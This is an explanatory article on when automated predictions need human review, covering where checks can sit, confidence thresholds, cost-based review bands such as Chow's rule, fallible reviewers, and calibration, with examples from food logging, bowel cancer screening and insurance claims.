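# When Automated Predictions and Classifications Need a Human Check

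## What a human check is and where it can sit

Software now labels photographs, reads medical scans, screens insurance requests and detects irregular heartbeats from a wristwatch, and some of its outputs are wrong. A human check is any point at which a person can confirm, change or stop an output. Researchers and lawmakers usually call this subject "human oversight". *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines it as a deliberate activity in which someone has the job of monitoring a system and intervening in it, and which succeeds if harm becomes less likely or less severe. People can't review every output, so whoever builds a system has to decide which outputs take effect without review, which ones a person sees first, and who that person is.

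A human check can sit at several points, and checks at different points catch different mistakes. An invented example shows most of the options. A woman photographs a plate of rice, green beans and pale fried cubes. Her food-logging app labels the cubes as chicken, estimates 180 grams of rice, 120 of chicken and 80 of beans, and writes about 460 kilocalories into her diary. The cubes are actually tofu, and she fried them in a tablespoon of oil, which adds roughly 120 kilocalories and does not show in the photograph. She could have weighed the plate before photographing it, corrected the draft entry before saving it, or corrected it in the diary that evening. A dietitian who follows her diary could question the entry on Friday. Someone at the company could also review a few hundred old entries to see how often "chicken" was right.

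### Scores, thresholds and two ways to be wrong

A prediction, such as the 180 grams of rice, is an output that software estimates from an input. A classification is a prediction that has to come from a fixed list, such as the names of foods. *Things Machine Learning Models Know That They Don't Know* (Ruggieri and Pugnana, 2025) defines a predictor as a function *f* from a space of inputs *X* to a space of targets *Y*, and *f* is a classifier when *Y* is a finite set of classes. For the cubes, the app's classifier might assign a probability of 0.74 to chicken, 0.21 to tofu and 0.05 to everything else. The highest of these numbers is commonly used as the confidence score, which estimates how likely the answer is to be right. The score is well calibrated if about 74 of every 100 labels with a score of 0.74 turn out to be correct, but this isn't guaranteed.

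A threshold is a cut-off on such a score. If the designers set it at 0.80, the app accepts any label that scores above 0.80 and asks the user about the rest. It adds the rice (0.96) and beans (0.93) to the diary and asks about the cubes. With a threshold of 0.70, it would add the wrong label for the cubes without asking. No threshold would have made the app ask about the oil, because it made no prediction about oil, so there was no score.

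A false positive reports something that is absent, and a false negative misses something that is present. Labeling the tofu in the lunch as chicken produces both, since the diary now lists chicken and omits tofu. The missing oil is another false negative.

The same ideas apply to bowel cancer screening in England, where the results are easier to count. People aged 50 to 74 post a stool sample to a laboratory, which measures the blood in it in micrograms of haemoglobin per gram. If the level is above a threshold, the programme invites the person for more tests, which can include a colonoscopy, an examination of the lining of the bowel. The threshold works on this measurement in the same way as it would on a confidence score. A false positive is someone above the threshold with a healthy bowel, and a false negative is someone below it with cancer.

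Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other, so the right threshold depends on how serious each kind is. *Faecal immunochemical testing in bowel cancer screening* estimated from a pilot with 27,238 participants that a threshold of 120 finds 47.8% of cancers, while a threshold of 20 finds 82.2% but sends 7.8% of all participants for colonoscopy. England is now moving from 120 to 80. NHS England's *NHS to detect and prevent thousands more bowel cancers* (2026) expects the share of participants who need further tests to rise from about 2 in 100 to 3 in 100. University of Sheffield modellers, cited in the UK National Screening Committee's *More sensitive bowel cancer screening test implemented* (2026), predicted 36% more positive results and 663 more cancers found each year.

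Even at a threshold of 80, which Scotland already uses, the test misses many bowel cancers. *Risk factors and clinical consequences of interval cancers* reports that doctors in one Scottish region diagnosed 546 bowel cancers within two years of screening, of which only 289 followed a positive result. Some of the other 257 may have begun to bleed only after the person posted the sample, so they shouldn't all be counted as misses.

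The colonoscopy checks only the positive results of the blood test, so it can expose false positives but not false negatives. People below the threshold are not checked again until the next kit arrives two years later, unless symptoms take them to a doctor first. Any check done only after a positive result will miss false negatives in the same way.

### Before, after, on appeal, by sample

Places for a human check differ in what happens if the person does nothing. In *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, Baum and Laux (2026) use "gate" for a person who must approve before there is any output, and "switch" for a person who may veto or correct an output that otherwise goes ahead. If the reviewer is off sick, a process with a gate produces no output, while one with a switch releases its output unchecked. An older scale of automation treats the move from "acts if the human approves" to "acts unless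 the human vetoes in time" as one step among many.

**A person can approve each output before it takes effect.** The food-logging app MacroFactor lets users review, adjust and confirm every entry before logging it, and recommends that everyone do so. Approval can stop an error before it has any consequences, so it is the natural choice for actions nobody can undo. It takes a person's time on every case and delays correct outputs as well as wrong ones. It doesn't stop errors the approver cannot see. An approver who agrees out of habit (automation bias is the term for accepting an output despite evidence against it) still counts as a gate in Baum and Laux's sense, but lets every output through. Some outputs come too fast for anyone to approve. Baum and Laux give the example of a car's emergency braking, where a person can adjust the trigger distance in advance but cannot step in when the car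 brakes.

**Correction afterwards.** In the food diary Fddb, users can open an entry made from a photograph at any time and change the quantity. This takes little effort, because nobody has to act when the output was right. If somebody notices a mistake, correcting it keeps it out of the weekly totals, but cannot undo what it has already caused. If the woman with the tofu has diabetes and chose an insulin dose from the logged carbohydrate, editing the diary at bedtime does not change the dose. A correction also has to update the values that depend on it. An entry renamed "tofu" is still wrong if it keeps the nutrients of chicken. *Toward Low-Burden Image-Based Dietary Assessment Through Human-AI Collaborative Correction* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) points out that the identity of a food determines the available portion sizes, that portions map to gram weights, and that identity and amount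 together determine the nutrients.

**Appeal by the person affected.** Appeal matters when somebody else controls the output and the person affected can't simply edit it, as she could her own food diary. For example, American health insurers must authorise some treatments before they will pay for them. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026) covers the private plans within Medicare, the US public insurance scheme chiefly for older people. The insurers refused 4.1 million requests wholly or partly. Only 11.5% of those refusals were appealed, which left about 3.6 million unchallenged. Insurers reversed 80.7% of the appealed refusals at least in part.

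These figures don't measure software error, because they mix automated refusals with refusals by staff and, as KFF notes, some requests may just have lacked documents the first time. The unchallenged refusals may have been wrong less often than 80.7% of the time, since people presumably appeal when they expect to win. Becker's Payer Issues' *Where prior authorization stands* gives a lower reversal rate of 67% for 2025, from a different data set. On online platforms in the European Union, users appealed 165 million content moderation decisions through the platforms' own procedures and won 30% of them, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act* (2026). Appeal therefore corrects many decisions, but it does so late and only for people who know they can ask. It also corrects mostly wrongful refusals, because an applicant whom the system wrongly approves has no reason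 to complain.

**Auditing of samples.** An auditor draws past outputs at random and compares them with the truth. If a fault affects a share *p* of outputs, a sample of *n* contains at least one instance with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With 200 diary entries, the auditor has about a 98% chance of finding a fault that affects 2 entries in 100, but only an 18% chance of finding one that affects 1 in 1,000. Audits are therefore poor at finding rare faults, even serious ones. They can also reveal a consistent bias that no user would notice from one meal. epocrates' *AI calorie-counting apps miss a third of meal calories* (2026) describes a test on this principle, in which researchers compared four photo apps with weighed meals.

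An audit cannot help the person whose case is in the sample. Baum and Laux note that periodic review in general changes future outputs but not decisions already made. (If outputs wait for the review before release, the review is a slower form of approval.) *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) likewise warns that reviewing only aggregate performance reveals harm to an individual late. It recommends combining methods according to the stakes and keeping case-by-case approval for decisions above a certain value or about vulnerable people.

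### Who checks, and with what

Even a well-placed check is of little use if the checker has nothing to add. *AI, Meet Human* (Punzi, Pellungrini and colleagues, 2024) defines the checker's task as a function that takes the machine's input, the machine's answer, and *Z*, the expertise available only to the human, and returns "accept" or "reject". When *Z* is empty, the checker has only the evidence the machine had, so the check helps only if the checker interprets that evidence better than the machine does.

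For the lunch, the user has a large *Z* because she knows that the cubes are tofu and that there was oil. On other days she knows which milk she used or what was in the filling. Liu and colleagues stress that some of this uncertainty would remain even with a better model, because the information is missing from the image. However, the user may be no better than the app at guessing weights in grams.

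A dietitian is in almost the opposite position. *FoodLogAthl-218* (2025) describes a Japanese research app whose users share their food records with an assigned dietitian, who reviews them and gives advice. The dietitian did not see the meal being cooked and, from the photograph alone, would miss the oil just as the app did. But a dietitian knows how people usually cook such a dish, and would find a month of fried food with no fat in the diary odd enough to ask about. In medicine, the reviewer often has facts that the software was not given. Ruggieri and Pugnana mention additional test results, and Baum and Laux describe a radiologist who weighs the patient's history alongside the areas a program has flagged on a mammogram.

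The remaining option is to take a second measurement, which adds new evidence instead of relying on judgement. MacroFactor suggests photographing the plate with a food scale in view, which records the total weight but not how much of it is rice. A colonoscopy adds more to the bowel test, because a doctor looks at the bowel directly instead of inferring its condition from traces of blood. Somebody still has to order the measurement and act on the result, and measuring can take a lot of resources. The lower English threshold, for example, means 35% more screening colonoscopies each year.

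### The dispute over human checks

Researchers disagree about how much human checks help. Those in favour start from *Z*: people know things that are not in the data, so they catch errors that no improvement to the model would remove. Gaube and colleagues note that many fields regard human oversight as a critical and perhaps final safeguard. Another argument is that when a decision denies someone a treatment or a benefit, a person should have to answer for it, even if the software makes fewer mistakes than the staff. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* sets the condition that the system's behaviour should be traceable to a human who understood it and could influence it.

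Sceptics say that human checks create practical problems and, more seriously, that people spoil good outputs. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (2026), a review of the research literature, finds that continuous manual validation raises costs and mental workload, and that reviewers may apply different ideas of what counts as correct. In *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025), participants used a model's verdicts to help them judge whether statements were truthful or deceptive. The model was right 90% of the time, but participants who saw its verdicts were right 76% of the time, so they would have done better to copy it. *Humanwashing* (2026) cites a review by Vaccaro and colleagues of more than a hundred studies, which found that people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone.

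Sceptics also dispute the answerability argument for human checks. *AI and Human Oversight* (2025) repeats a warning about the "moral crumple zone", in which clinicians and even patients take the blame for failures that began inside an opaque system. Gaube and colleagues, who support oversight, concede much of this. They write that poorly designed oversight can make people responsible without giving them the power to prevent harm.

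The accuracy evidence is less one-sided than it looks. People are bad at detecting lies, so the deception experiment is close to the least favourable case for a human check. The Vaccaro review also uses a demanding standard, because a pair can beat the person working alone and still lose to the machine working alone. It found losses where the AI was better than the human, but gains where it was not. Within the lunch entry, the app may well be better at estimating grams, but the woman is certainly better at identifying ingredients. Asking her whether the cubes are chicken or tofu, and whether there was any oil, addresses both mistakes, whereas asking her to approve "460 kilocalories" makes little use of what she knows.

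## When a check is worth its cost

The woman with the tofu knows more about her lunch than the app does, but each question takes her a few seconds, and she would soon stop using an app that asked about every ingredient of every meal. A check is worth making when the errors it prevents would cost more than the check. A designer can work out which cases meet that condition from three costs and an estimate of how likely an error is.

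Suppose a health insurer uses software to look for duplicate claims, such as one physiotherapy session billed twice. The software gives each claim a probability *p* of being a duplicate. Paying a duplicate costs the insurer £100, and refusing a genuine claim costs it £10 in phone calls and reprocessing. A claims examiner can check a claim before the insurer decides, which takes about two minutes and costs £1.

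### The rule for a perfect reviewer

The software is looking for duplicates, so a duplicate that the insurer pays is a false negative and a genuine claim that it refuses is a false positive. Call the cost of a false negative *N*, the cost of a false positive *F* and the cost of a review *r*, and suppose for now that the examiner is always right. The insurer can do one of three things with a claim:

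- Pay it unchecked, which loses *N* with probability *p*, or *pN* on average.
- Refuse it unchecked, which loses *F* with probability 1 − *p*, or (1 − *p*)*F* on average.
- Send it to the examiner, which costs *r* whatever *p* is.

Reviewing is cheaper than paying if *r* < *pN*, which means *p* > *r*/*N*. It is cheaper than refusing if *r* < (1 − *p*)*F*, which means *p* < 1 − *r*/*F*. The review band, the range of scores that go to a person, therefore runs from *r*/*N* to 1 − *r*/*F*. At the insurer's prices, that is 1/100 to 1 − 1/10, or 0.01 to 0.90.

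This band is lopsided because paying a duplicate claim costs more than refusing a genuine one. The examiner should check a claim that is 98% likely to be genuine, since paying it unchecked loses £2 on average and checking it costs £1. She can refuse a claim that is 92% likely to be a duplicate without checking it, because that loses only 80p on average.

Without an examiner, the insurer would need a single cut-off at the point where paying and refusing cost the same on average, which is *F*/(*N* + *F*), or 0.091. The average loss without a review is highest there, at £9.09 for either action. If a review cost more than £9.09, no claim would be worth reviewing and the band would be empty.

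The formula also works backwards, from thresholds to the error costs they imply. An insurer that sends every claim scored between 0.20 and 0.80 to a £1 review is acting as if either kind of error cost £5. *A New Strategy of Cost-Free Learning in the Class Imbalance Problem* (2013) derives "equivalent" costs from thresholds in a similar way. This calculation is a good test of thresholds that somebody chose because they were round numbers.

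### Chow's rule

If both errors cost the same, the band is symmetrical. When each error costs 1 and a review costs *c*, it runs from *c* to 1 − *c*. This is Chow's rule, which engineers usually trace to *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970). The idea grew out of work on machines that read printed characters. Chow (1957) had already assigned weights to rejection, correct recognition and the various types of error to design the best possible machine.

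*Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that the rule needs accurate probabilities only near the two thresholds. If *c* is 0.2, any case above 0.8 is automatically classified as positive, whether its true probability is 0.88 or 0.96. Near the thresholds, the rule uses *p* without correcting it, so a badly calibrated score sends the wrong cases to review.

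With more than two classes, the system hands a case over when the highest probability is no more than 1 − *c*. The food app's threshold of 0.80, which made it ask about the cubes, is right if a question is a fifth as bad as a wrong label. If a question is three tenths as bad, the threshold should be 0.70 and the app should not ask about them. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) writes *c* as *c*(*x*), so it can differ from case to case. For example, a question is a small interruption while the user is still holding her phone over the plate, but a much bigger one in the middle of a meeting.

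Chow's rule assumes that all wrong labels are equally bad. Logging tofu as chicken changes the calories only a little, but it could matter a lot to someone who has to avoid soya.

For numerical outputs, such as 180 grams of rice, the equivalent is to ask when the expected harm from an error exceeds the burden of asking. The width of the model's uncertainty interval can be a poor guide to the size of that error. Inácio, Cerqueira and colleagues (2026) warn in *Selective Time Series Forecasting via Metalearning* that a wide interval does not necessarily mean a large error, and that intervals can be narrow where a model is systematically wrong. For example, an app that always ignores cooking oil could give a narrow calorie range that is well below the true figure.

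### When the reviewer makes mistakes

Suppose the examiner passes 10% of duplicates as genuine and wrongly flags 5% of genuine claims. A review still costs £1, but the insurer now also pays for her mistakes, which come to 10% of £100 if the claim is a duplicate and 5% of £10 if it is genuine. The average cost of a review becomes

1 + 10*p* + 0.5(1 − *p*) = 1.5 + 9.5*p*

Reviewing is now better than paying when 100*p* > 1.5 + 9.5*p*, so when *p* is above 0.017. It is better than refusing when 10(1 − *p*) > 1.5 + 9.5*p*, so when *p* is below 0.44. The range of *p* in which reviewing is the best option has shrunk from 0.01–0.90 to 0.017–0.44.

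| Chance that the claim is a duplicate | Pay unchecked | Refuse unchecked | Perfect examiner | Fallible examiner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | £0.50 | £9.95 | £1.00 | £1.55 |
| 0.05 | £5.00 | £9.50 | £1.00 | £1.98 |
| 0.30 | £30.00 | £7.00 | £1.00 | £4.35 |
| 0.60 | £60.00 | £4.00 | £1.00 | £7.20 |
| 0.95 | £95.00 | £0.50 | £1.00 | £10.53 |

Almost all of the shrinkage is at the top, where the insurer would have refused the claims without a review. Suppose 100 claims have a score of 0.60, and 60 are duplicates and 40 are genuine. Refusing them all costs £400. If the examiner reviews them instead, she approves 38 of the genuine claims, which saves £380. She also approves 6 duplicates that the software would have stopped, which loses £600, and her time costs £100. The insurer ends up £320 worse off than if it had refused them all.

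At the bottom of the range, the insurer would have paid the claim anyway, so it loses nothing extra if the reviewer misses a duplicate. The lower limit rises only slightly, mostly because she wrongly flags some genuine claims.

Her opinion on a claim at 0.60 also doesn't change what the insurer should do. Even if she calls it genuine, the chance that it is a duplicate falls to 14%, which is still above the 9.1% at which refusing becomes cheaper, so the insurer should refuse it. For this examiner, no claim above 0.49 would be worth reviewing even if she worked for free. Doctors apply the same principle to medical tests. *Decision-making in the diagnosis of tuberculous meningitis* says that tests are useful only if the result is likely to influence how doctors manage the patient.

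Medicine has used this version of the rule for decades. In *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980), Pauker and Kassirer derived a "testing" threshold, below which the doctor should neither test nor treat, and a "test-treatment" threshold, above which the doctor should treat without testing. *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB* describes this as dividing the single threshold for treatment into two. Böttcher and Felder (2025), in *Determining the Optimal Sequence of Multiple Tests*, give general formulas. For a reviewer who misses a share *m* of positives and wrongly flags a share *w* of negatives, they amount to:

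- lower threshold = (*r* + *wF*) / ((1 − *m*)*N* + *wF*)
- upper threshold = ((1 − *w*)*F* − *r*) / ((1 − *w*)*F* + *mN*)

If *m* and *w* are both zero, these reduce to *r*/*N* and 1 − *r*/*F*. Böttcher and Felder also show that a check is worth most at the cut-off that would apply without it, here 0.091. At that point the fallible examiner saves £6.73 per claim after her fee, compared with £8.09 for a perfect one. She could be much less accurate and still be worth her £1 fee there. The band disappears only if she misses 84% of duplicates.

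### More cases than reviewers

So far we have assumed that the insurer can always buy another two minutes of an examiner's time. More often a team has a fixed number of people, and the designer has to choose which cases they see. Muric and Minton (2026), in *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems*, study two thresholds under a fixed review budget. If the aim is to get the most decisions right, the value of reviewing a case is min(*p*, 1 − *p*), the chance that the more likely answer is wrong. This value is highest when *p* is 0.5, so reviewers should start with the cases closest to 0.5 and work outwards until the budget runs out.

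Returns diminish for the same reason. At a score of 0.5, two reviews prevent one error on average, whereas at 0.95 it takes twenty.

The insurer can do the same in pounds. The amount at stake in a claim is the smaller of 100*p* and 10(1 − *p*), so an examiner who makes no mistakes but has little time should begin with claims whose *p* is near 0.091. To find the band of claims she has time to review in a day, the insurer can assume that a review costs more than it does. At an assumed cost of £4, the band narrows to 0.04–0.60.

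A different aim moves the band. Engineers often judge a classifier by its F1 score, which combines the share of positive results that are true with the share of real positives that the classifier finds:

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

TP, FP and FN are the numbers of true positives, false positives and false negatives. The formula leaves out true negatives, so correctly leaving a negative case alone does not raise F1. Muric and Minton note that the cut-off that maximises F1 is always half the best possible F1. If the best possible F1 is 0.80, the cut-off is 0.40, and the most useful cases to review are no longer centred on 0.5.

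They also simulated 10,000 cases at a time, running each of 900 pairs of thresholds 100 times. When the scores clustered evenly near 0 and 1, sending 20% of cases to reviewers gave an F1 of about 0.93 at best, and further reviews added less and less. They then tried the method on scores from their company's software for deciding whether two records describe the same thing. Reviewing fewer than 3% of pairs gave an F1 above 0.985, because very few scores were in the middle.

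That last figure is weaker evidence than it looks because Muric and Minton had no correct answers for those records. They calculated F1 from the scores themselves, assuming that a pair with a score of 0.95 is a match 95% of the time. They state that they assume perfect calibration and reviewers who never make a mistake throughout the paper.

Their formal objective is also odd because it counts only true positives, and counts them equally whether the software or a reviewer finds them, so the upper threshold drops out of the formula. Under the formula as written, a company could maximise the objective by labelling everything positive and reviewing nothing. They avoid this in the simulations by keeping the upper threshold at 0.50 or above, and they allow in a footnote that a designer could count all correct decisions instead. That alternative leads to min(*p*, 1 − *p*) and is the more sensible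 choice.

*Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (Alves, Leitão and colleagues, 2024) drops the assumption that reviewers are perfect. Its method estimates how likely each fraud analyst is to be right about each case, then assigns cases to minimize the total cost of errors. It limits how many cases each analyst receives per batch, such as a working day, because spare time on one day can't be used to review another day's cases. Across six fraud scenarios, the method reduced the cost of errors by 8.4% on average. However, the nine analysts were simulated, so the saving depends on how well the researchers imitated human error.

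### Testing the software and the reviewers together

A designer may find it easier to say "we need three quarters of these to be right" than to put a price on each error. Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *READY or Not*, start from such a target and look for the least review that meets it. They measure the whole process, people included:

reliability = *c* × *a* + (1 − *c*) × *h*

Here *c* is coverage (the share of cases that no person reviews), *a* is the share of unreviewed cases that are right, and *h* is the share of reviewed cases that are right after review.

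Researchers tested 16 AI systems on 750 questions about hospital records, such as whether a patient in intensive care developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. Each system gave a verdict and a confidence level, and verdicts below a confidence threshold counted as going to a clinician. The researchers chose each system's threshold on half the cases and tested it, unchanged, on the other half. A system passed if the lower end of the 95% confidence bound on its reliability was at least 76%.

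On their own, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5 were almost equally accurate, at 72.8% and 72.5%. To pass, GPT-5.4 needed a clinician to review 39.2% of its cases, while Sonnet 5 needed review of 29.6%. Sonnet 5's stated confidence better distinguished its right answers from its wrong ones, so its threshold sent fewer correct verdicts to the clinician. Even with less review, Sonnet 5 had the higher estimated reliability, 85.6% against 82.8%.

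The amount of review at a single target is still a noisy measure. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave only five levels of confidence across all its answers, which left so few thresholds to choose from that it could pass only by sending every case to a person. GLM-5.2 reached 76.2% with 10.9% of cases reviewed, just over the target, but failed because its lower bound was only 72.5%. A threshold that barely works on one set of cases may well not work on the next, so Chatrath and colleagues aimed five percentage points above the target when choosing thresholds. Across the range of targets, 95% of their thresholds passed with that margin, compared with 46% without it.

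No clinician reviewed cases in this study. The researchers assumed that reviewers would get 90% of cases right. Because the unreviewed verdicts were less accurate than that, the whole process could not exceed 90% either. With the five-point margin, a target of 85% meant aiming for 90%, the most that the assumption allowed. This partly explains the discouraging result that every system needed review of more than 90% of cases to meet the target.

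Chatrath and colleagues address the assumption by calculating how accurate reviewers must be for each system to pass. Sonnet 5 needs reviewers who are right at least 67.7% of the time, GPT-5.4 needs 80.5%, and GPT-5.6-Luna needs 89.0%. These thresholds are probably the most useful numbers in the paper for a designer, because a hospital can test its own clinicians against them before it buys a system.

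### What the formula leaves out

The values used in the formula are guesses, and some are hard to improve. Doctors have used treatment thresholds since the 1970s, yet *Decision-making in the diagnosis of tuberculous meningitis* finds no consensus on the best way to determine them. Even with good estimates, the formula leaves out several factors that can change the answer.

**Irreversible harm.** The formula works well when an error is easy to undo. Suppose the insurer can recover £90 of every duplicate from the clinic's next payment. A false negative then costs £10 instead of £100, and the lower threshold rises from 0.01 to 0.10. An irreversible error that costs £1 million would justify a £1 review at a probability of one in a million, but hardly any classifier can distinguish that probability from one in ten thousand. In practice, the designer then has to choose between having a person approve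 every case and not automating the decision.

Averages also don't distinguish a certain loss of £100 from a one in ten thousand chance of losing £1 million, because both average £100. Chatrath and colleagues allow for this with an optional limit on the probability of a severe failure, separate from the reliability target. The law may require a human check whether or not it is worth its cost.

**Harm to other people.** Wrongly refusing a claim costs the insurer £10, but it also leaves the patient £100 short for some weeks, and they may give up the physiotherapy. If that harm is valued at £90, a false positive costs £100 in total, and the band in which the fallible examiner is worth using moves from 0.017–0.44 to 0.06–0.90. Claims between 0.44 and 0.90, which the insurer's own costs justified refusing automatically, now need a human check. The number of phone calls is a poor guide to the harm,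 since most people whose requests American Medicare insurers refuse never appeal.

Every claim in the band has to wait for review, including the genuine ones. If a day's wait costs 50p and the queue is four days long, a review costs £3, and the band narrows to 0.03–0.70 even with a perfect examiner. A wider band also lengthens the queue for every claim in it. *Decision-making in the diagnosis of tuberculous meningitis* notes that withholding treatment does more harm when the patient is severely ill, and that the threshold shifts as the patient gets better or worse, so the same score can justify waiting for a check in one case and acting at once in another.

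**Correlated errors.** The insurer might measure the examiner's 10% miss rate on a random sample of claims, but her miss rate in the band may be higher. Many claims there have uncertain scores because the paperwork is confusing, and it may confuse her too. If she misses half of the duplicates there, the band shrinks to 0.03–0.14. Chatrath and colleagues give the same warning about cases that a threshold sends to review, and Alves and colleagues made their simulated analysts' errors depend on each case's features and the model's score. Böttcher and Felder assume that the errors of different tests are independent given the patient's true condition, but concede that results may be correlated in practice.

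A check has value only if the checker's verdict adds evidence beyond the score. An examiner who looks at the same two invoices as the software, sees a score of 0.30 and accepts it wastes £1, whatever the value of *p*. The examiner could add evidence by ringing the clinic to ask whether the patient came twice.

The insurer can test whether an examiner's check adds anything to the automated score. It can take a few hundred claims that all scored about 0.30, find out which were duplicates, and compare the claims the examiner called genuine with the ones she flagged. If about 30% of each group were duplicates, her check added nothing, however carefully she worked. If she missed 10% of the duplicates and wrongly flagged 5% of the genuine claims, about 4% of the claims she called genuine and 89% of those she flagged would be duplicates. A second program could also pass this test, and one that reads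 the clinic's appointment book might do better than a second examiner with the same two invoices.

### Questions for a designer, in order

1. Does the law require a person to decide, or could an error do harm that nobody can repair? If so, have a person approve every case, and use questions 4 and 5 to choose that person.
2. What does each kind of error cost, counting everyone it affects? If the answer is a guess, try a high and a low figure and see whether the band changes much.
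3. How much of that cost would remain if somebody corrected the error the next day? If very little would, let the output take effect and make it easy to correct.
4. What does the checker know, or what can they find out, that the software did not have? If the answer is nothing, and they are no better at reading the same evidence, find another checker or take a second measurement.
5. How often is that checker wrong about cases with uncertain scores? Measure this on cases where the right answer is known.
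6. What does one check cost, including the wait? Work out the two thresholds. If the lower one comes out above the upper one, leave the check out.
7. How many cases fall between the thresholds on a busy day? If there are more than the staff can handle, review those with the most at stake, and decide in advance what happens to the rest.

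## How a system picks the cases to hand over

The insurer's thresholds work only if its scores match the actual chance that a claim is a duplicate. If one in twenty claims that score 0.005 is a duplicate, the insurer pays them all unchecked and loses an average of £5 per claim, even if it calculated the threshold carefully. The simplest way to pick cases for a person is still to hand over the ones with low confidence scores. More elaborate methods also assess which answers remain plausible, or whether the person would do better than the machine.

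### Coverage and selective risk

In selective prediction, a system accepts its answers above a confidence threshold and hands over the rest. Coverage is the share of all cases that the system accepts. Ruggieri and Pugnana define selective risk as the error rate among those accepted cases.

Suppose a food app labels 1,000 photographs, and its designers later find out what was in each one:

| Confidence score | Photographs | Share right | Errors |
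|---|---|---|---|
| High | 600 | 98% | 12 |
| Middle | 300 | 85% | 45 |
| Low | 100 | 60% | 40 |

If the app decides every case, 97 labels are wrong, an error rate of 9.7%. If it asks the user about the low group, coverage falls to 90% and 57 of the remaining 900 labels are wrong, or 6.3%. If it also asks about the middle group, coverage falls to 60% and the error rate to 2.0%. The first 100 questions involve 40 wrong labels, whereas the next 300 involve only 45.

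A risk-coverage curve plots these error rates against the share of cases the system decides, for every possible threshold. Designers can use it to choose a threshold by fixing either quantity. If they can tolerate 5% errors, the app can decide 780 photographs, which are the high group and 180 of the middle one (assuming that scores within a group don't separate right answers from wrong ones). If they know instead that users will answer 200 questions, the error rate is 5.25%. Chow's rule also sets a threshold, by weighing the burden of a question against the harm of a wrong answer.

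A perfect score would rank all 903 right answers above all 97 wrong ones, so the app could decide 90% of cases with no errors. Rabanser (2025), in *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability*, calls the distance between the real curve and this ideal the selective classification gap. In the example, the gap is 6.3 percentage points at 90% coverage. A more accurate classifier would lower the whole curve, but a better ranking of the same answers would also help.

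The designers measured these error rates on a sample, so the true ones may be higher. With 12 errors in 600 photographs, the true rate could be as high as about 3.2% (at 95% confidence). *When should we trust the annotation?* (Jürgens, De Waele and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem in software that identifies molecules from mass spectra, using an existing algorithm. The designer chooses a target error rate and an acceptable chance of exceeding it, such as 5%. The algorithm calculates an upper limit on the error rate for each candidate threshold, and raises these limits to allow for having tried several thresholds. It then picks the threshold with the highest coverage among those whose limit is below the target.

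Jürgens and colleagues also found that a score can measure confidence in the wrong thing. Their software first predicts which chemical substructures a molecule contains, then searches a database for the best match. Uncertainty about the substructures was a poor guide to whether the match was correct, but uncertainty about the ranking of candidates was a good one. A food app could have the same problem, since a high score for "fried rice" is weak evidence that the calorie count is right.

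### Measuring and repairing calibration

A designer needs only the order of the scores to draw a risk-coverage curve. Deriving a threshold from costs also requires the scores to be probabilities, so the designer has to check calibration.

The usual method sorts cases with known answers into bins by score, then compares the average score in each bin with the share of answers that were right. Suppose the average scores in the three groups of photographs were 0.99, 0.93 and 0.80. The gaps between score and accuracy are then 1, 8 and 20 percentage points. The expected calibration error averages the gaps, weighted by the number of cases in each bin:

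0.6 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.08 + 0.1 × 0.20 = 0.05

The average error is only five points, but the gap in the low group is 20 points. If the app accepts any label that scores at least 0.80, it will accept many labels from a group in which four out of ten are wrong. A designer should therefore check the groups around the threshold before the average.

Engineers can often repair calibration without retraining the classifier. In temperature scaling, they divide the network's raw scores by a number *T* before converting them into probabilities. Values of *T* above 1 make the probabilities less extreme. With *T* = 2, the 0.74 for chicken becomes 0.56 and the 0.21 for tofu becomes 0.30, if "everything else" counts as a single label. Engineers choose the *T* that best fits a set of cases kept out of training. Another method replaces each score with the accuracy observed in its bin, so 0.80 becomes 0.60.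 This method can correct more complicated errors but needs enough labelled cases in every bin.

Neither repair does much to find more of the wrong answers. If the order of the scores stays the same, the same cases go to a person at any given coverage, and the risk-coverage curve doesn't change. Temperature scaling can reorder some cases when there are more than two labels, but there is no reason to expect the new order to be much better. In an extreme example, an app that gave every photograph a score of 0.903 would be perfectly calibrated on the 1,000 photographs but useless for choosing which ones to ask about. Rabanser concludes that calibration alone cannot fix ranking errors.

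*What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) describes a test for errors in how cases are ranked. The designer trains a second model to predict how badly the first will do on each case. If these predictions are no better than the first model's own uncertainty estimates, the ranking is already close to the best available. If they are better, they show which cases are misranked. For example, they might show that labels for breaded food are wrong more often than their scores suggest.

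### Errors that a low score won't reveal

In the food example, 12 wrong labels have high scores. Checking the whole high-score group would take 50 questions per error found, compared with 2.5 in the low-score group. Lowering coverage is therefore a very inefficient way to catch confident errors. A random audit can measure how common these errors are, and a second measurement can catch some of them.

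Scores can also be high even when the input is unlike anything in the training data. A classifier with a fixed list of foods divides its probability among the foods on the list. If tempeh isn't on the list, a photograph of tempeh still gets the label of another food, perhaps with a high score. Ruggieri and Pugnana distinguish between ambiguity rejection, for cases near the border between two classes, and novelty rejection, for cases far from the training data. Their example of novelty rejection is a health model that makes no prediction for patients younger than those it was trained on.

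Novelty is hard to measure. Jürgens and colleagues compared several measures on molecules chosen to differ structurally from those in the training data. Standard estimates of the model's lack of knowledge did not improve the selection of cases, but simple confidence measures, which need only one run of the model, did well. A designer should therefore test a novelty score against plain confidence before adopting it.

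The same score can also be less reliable for some people than for others. Suppose 1,000 labels have a score of 0.90. Of these, 800 are for dishes common in the training photographs and are right 95% of the time, while 200 are for dishes from a less familiar cuisine and are right 70% of the time. In total, 900 labels are right, so the score looks well calibrated. But labels for the less familiar dishes are wrong six times as often, and the system doesn't ask the people who eat them to check labels any more often. Checking calibration separately for each group would reveal the difference, provided the designers know which groups to look at.

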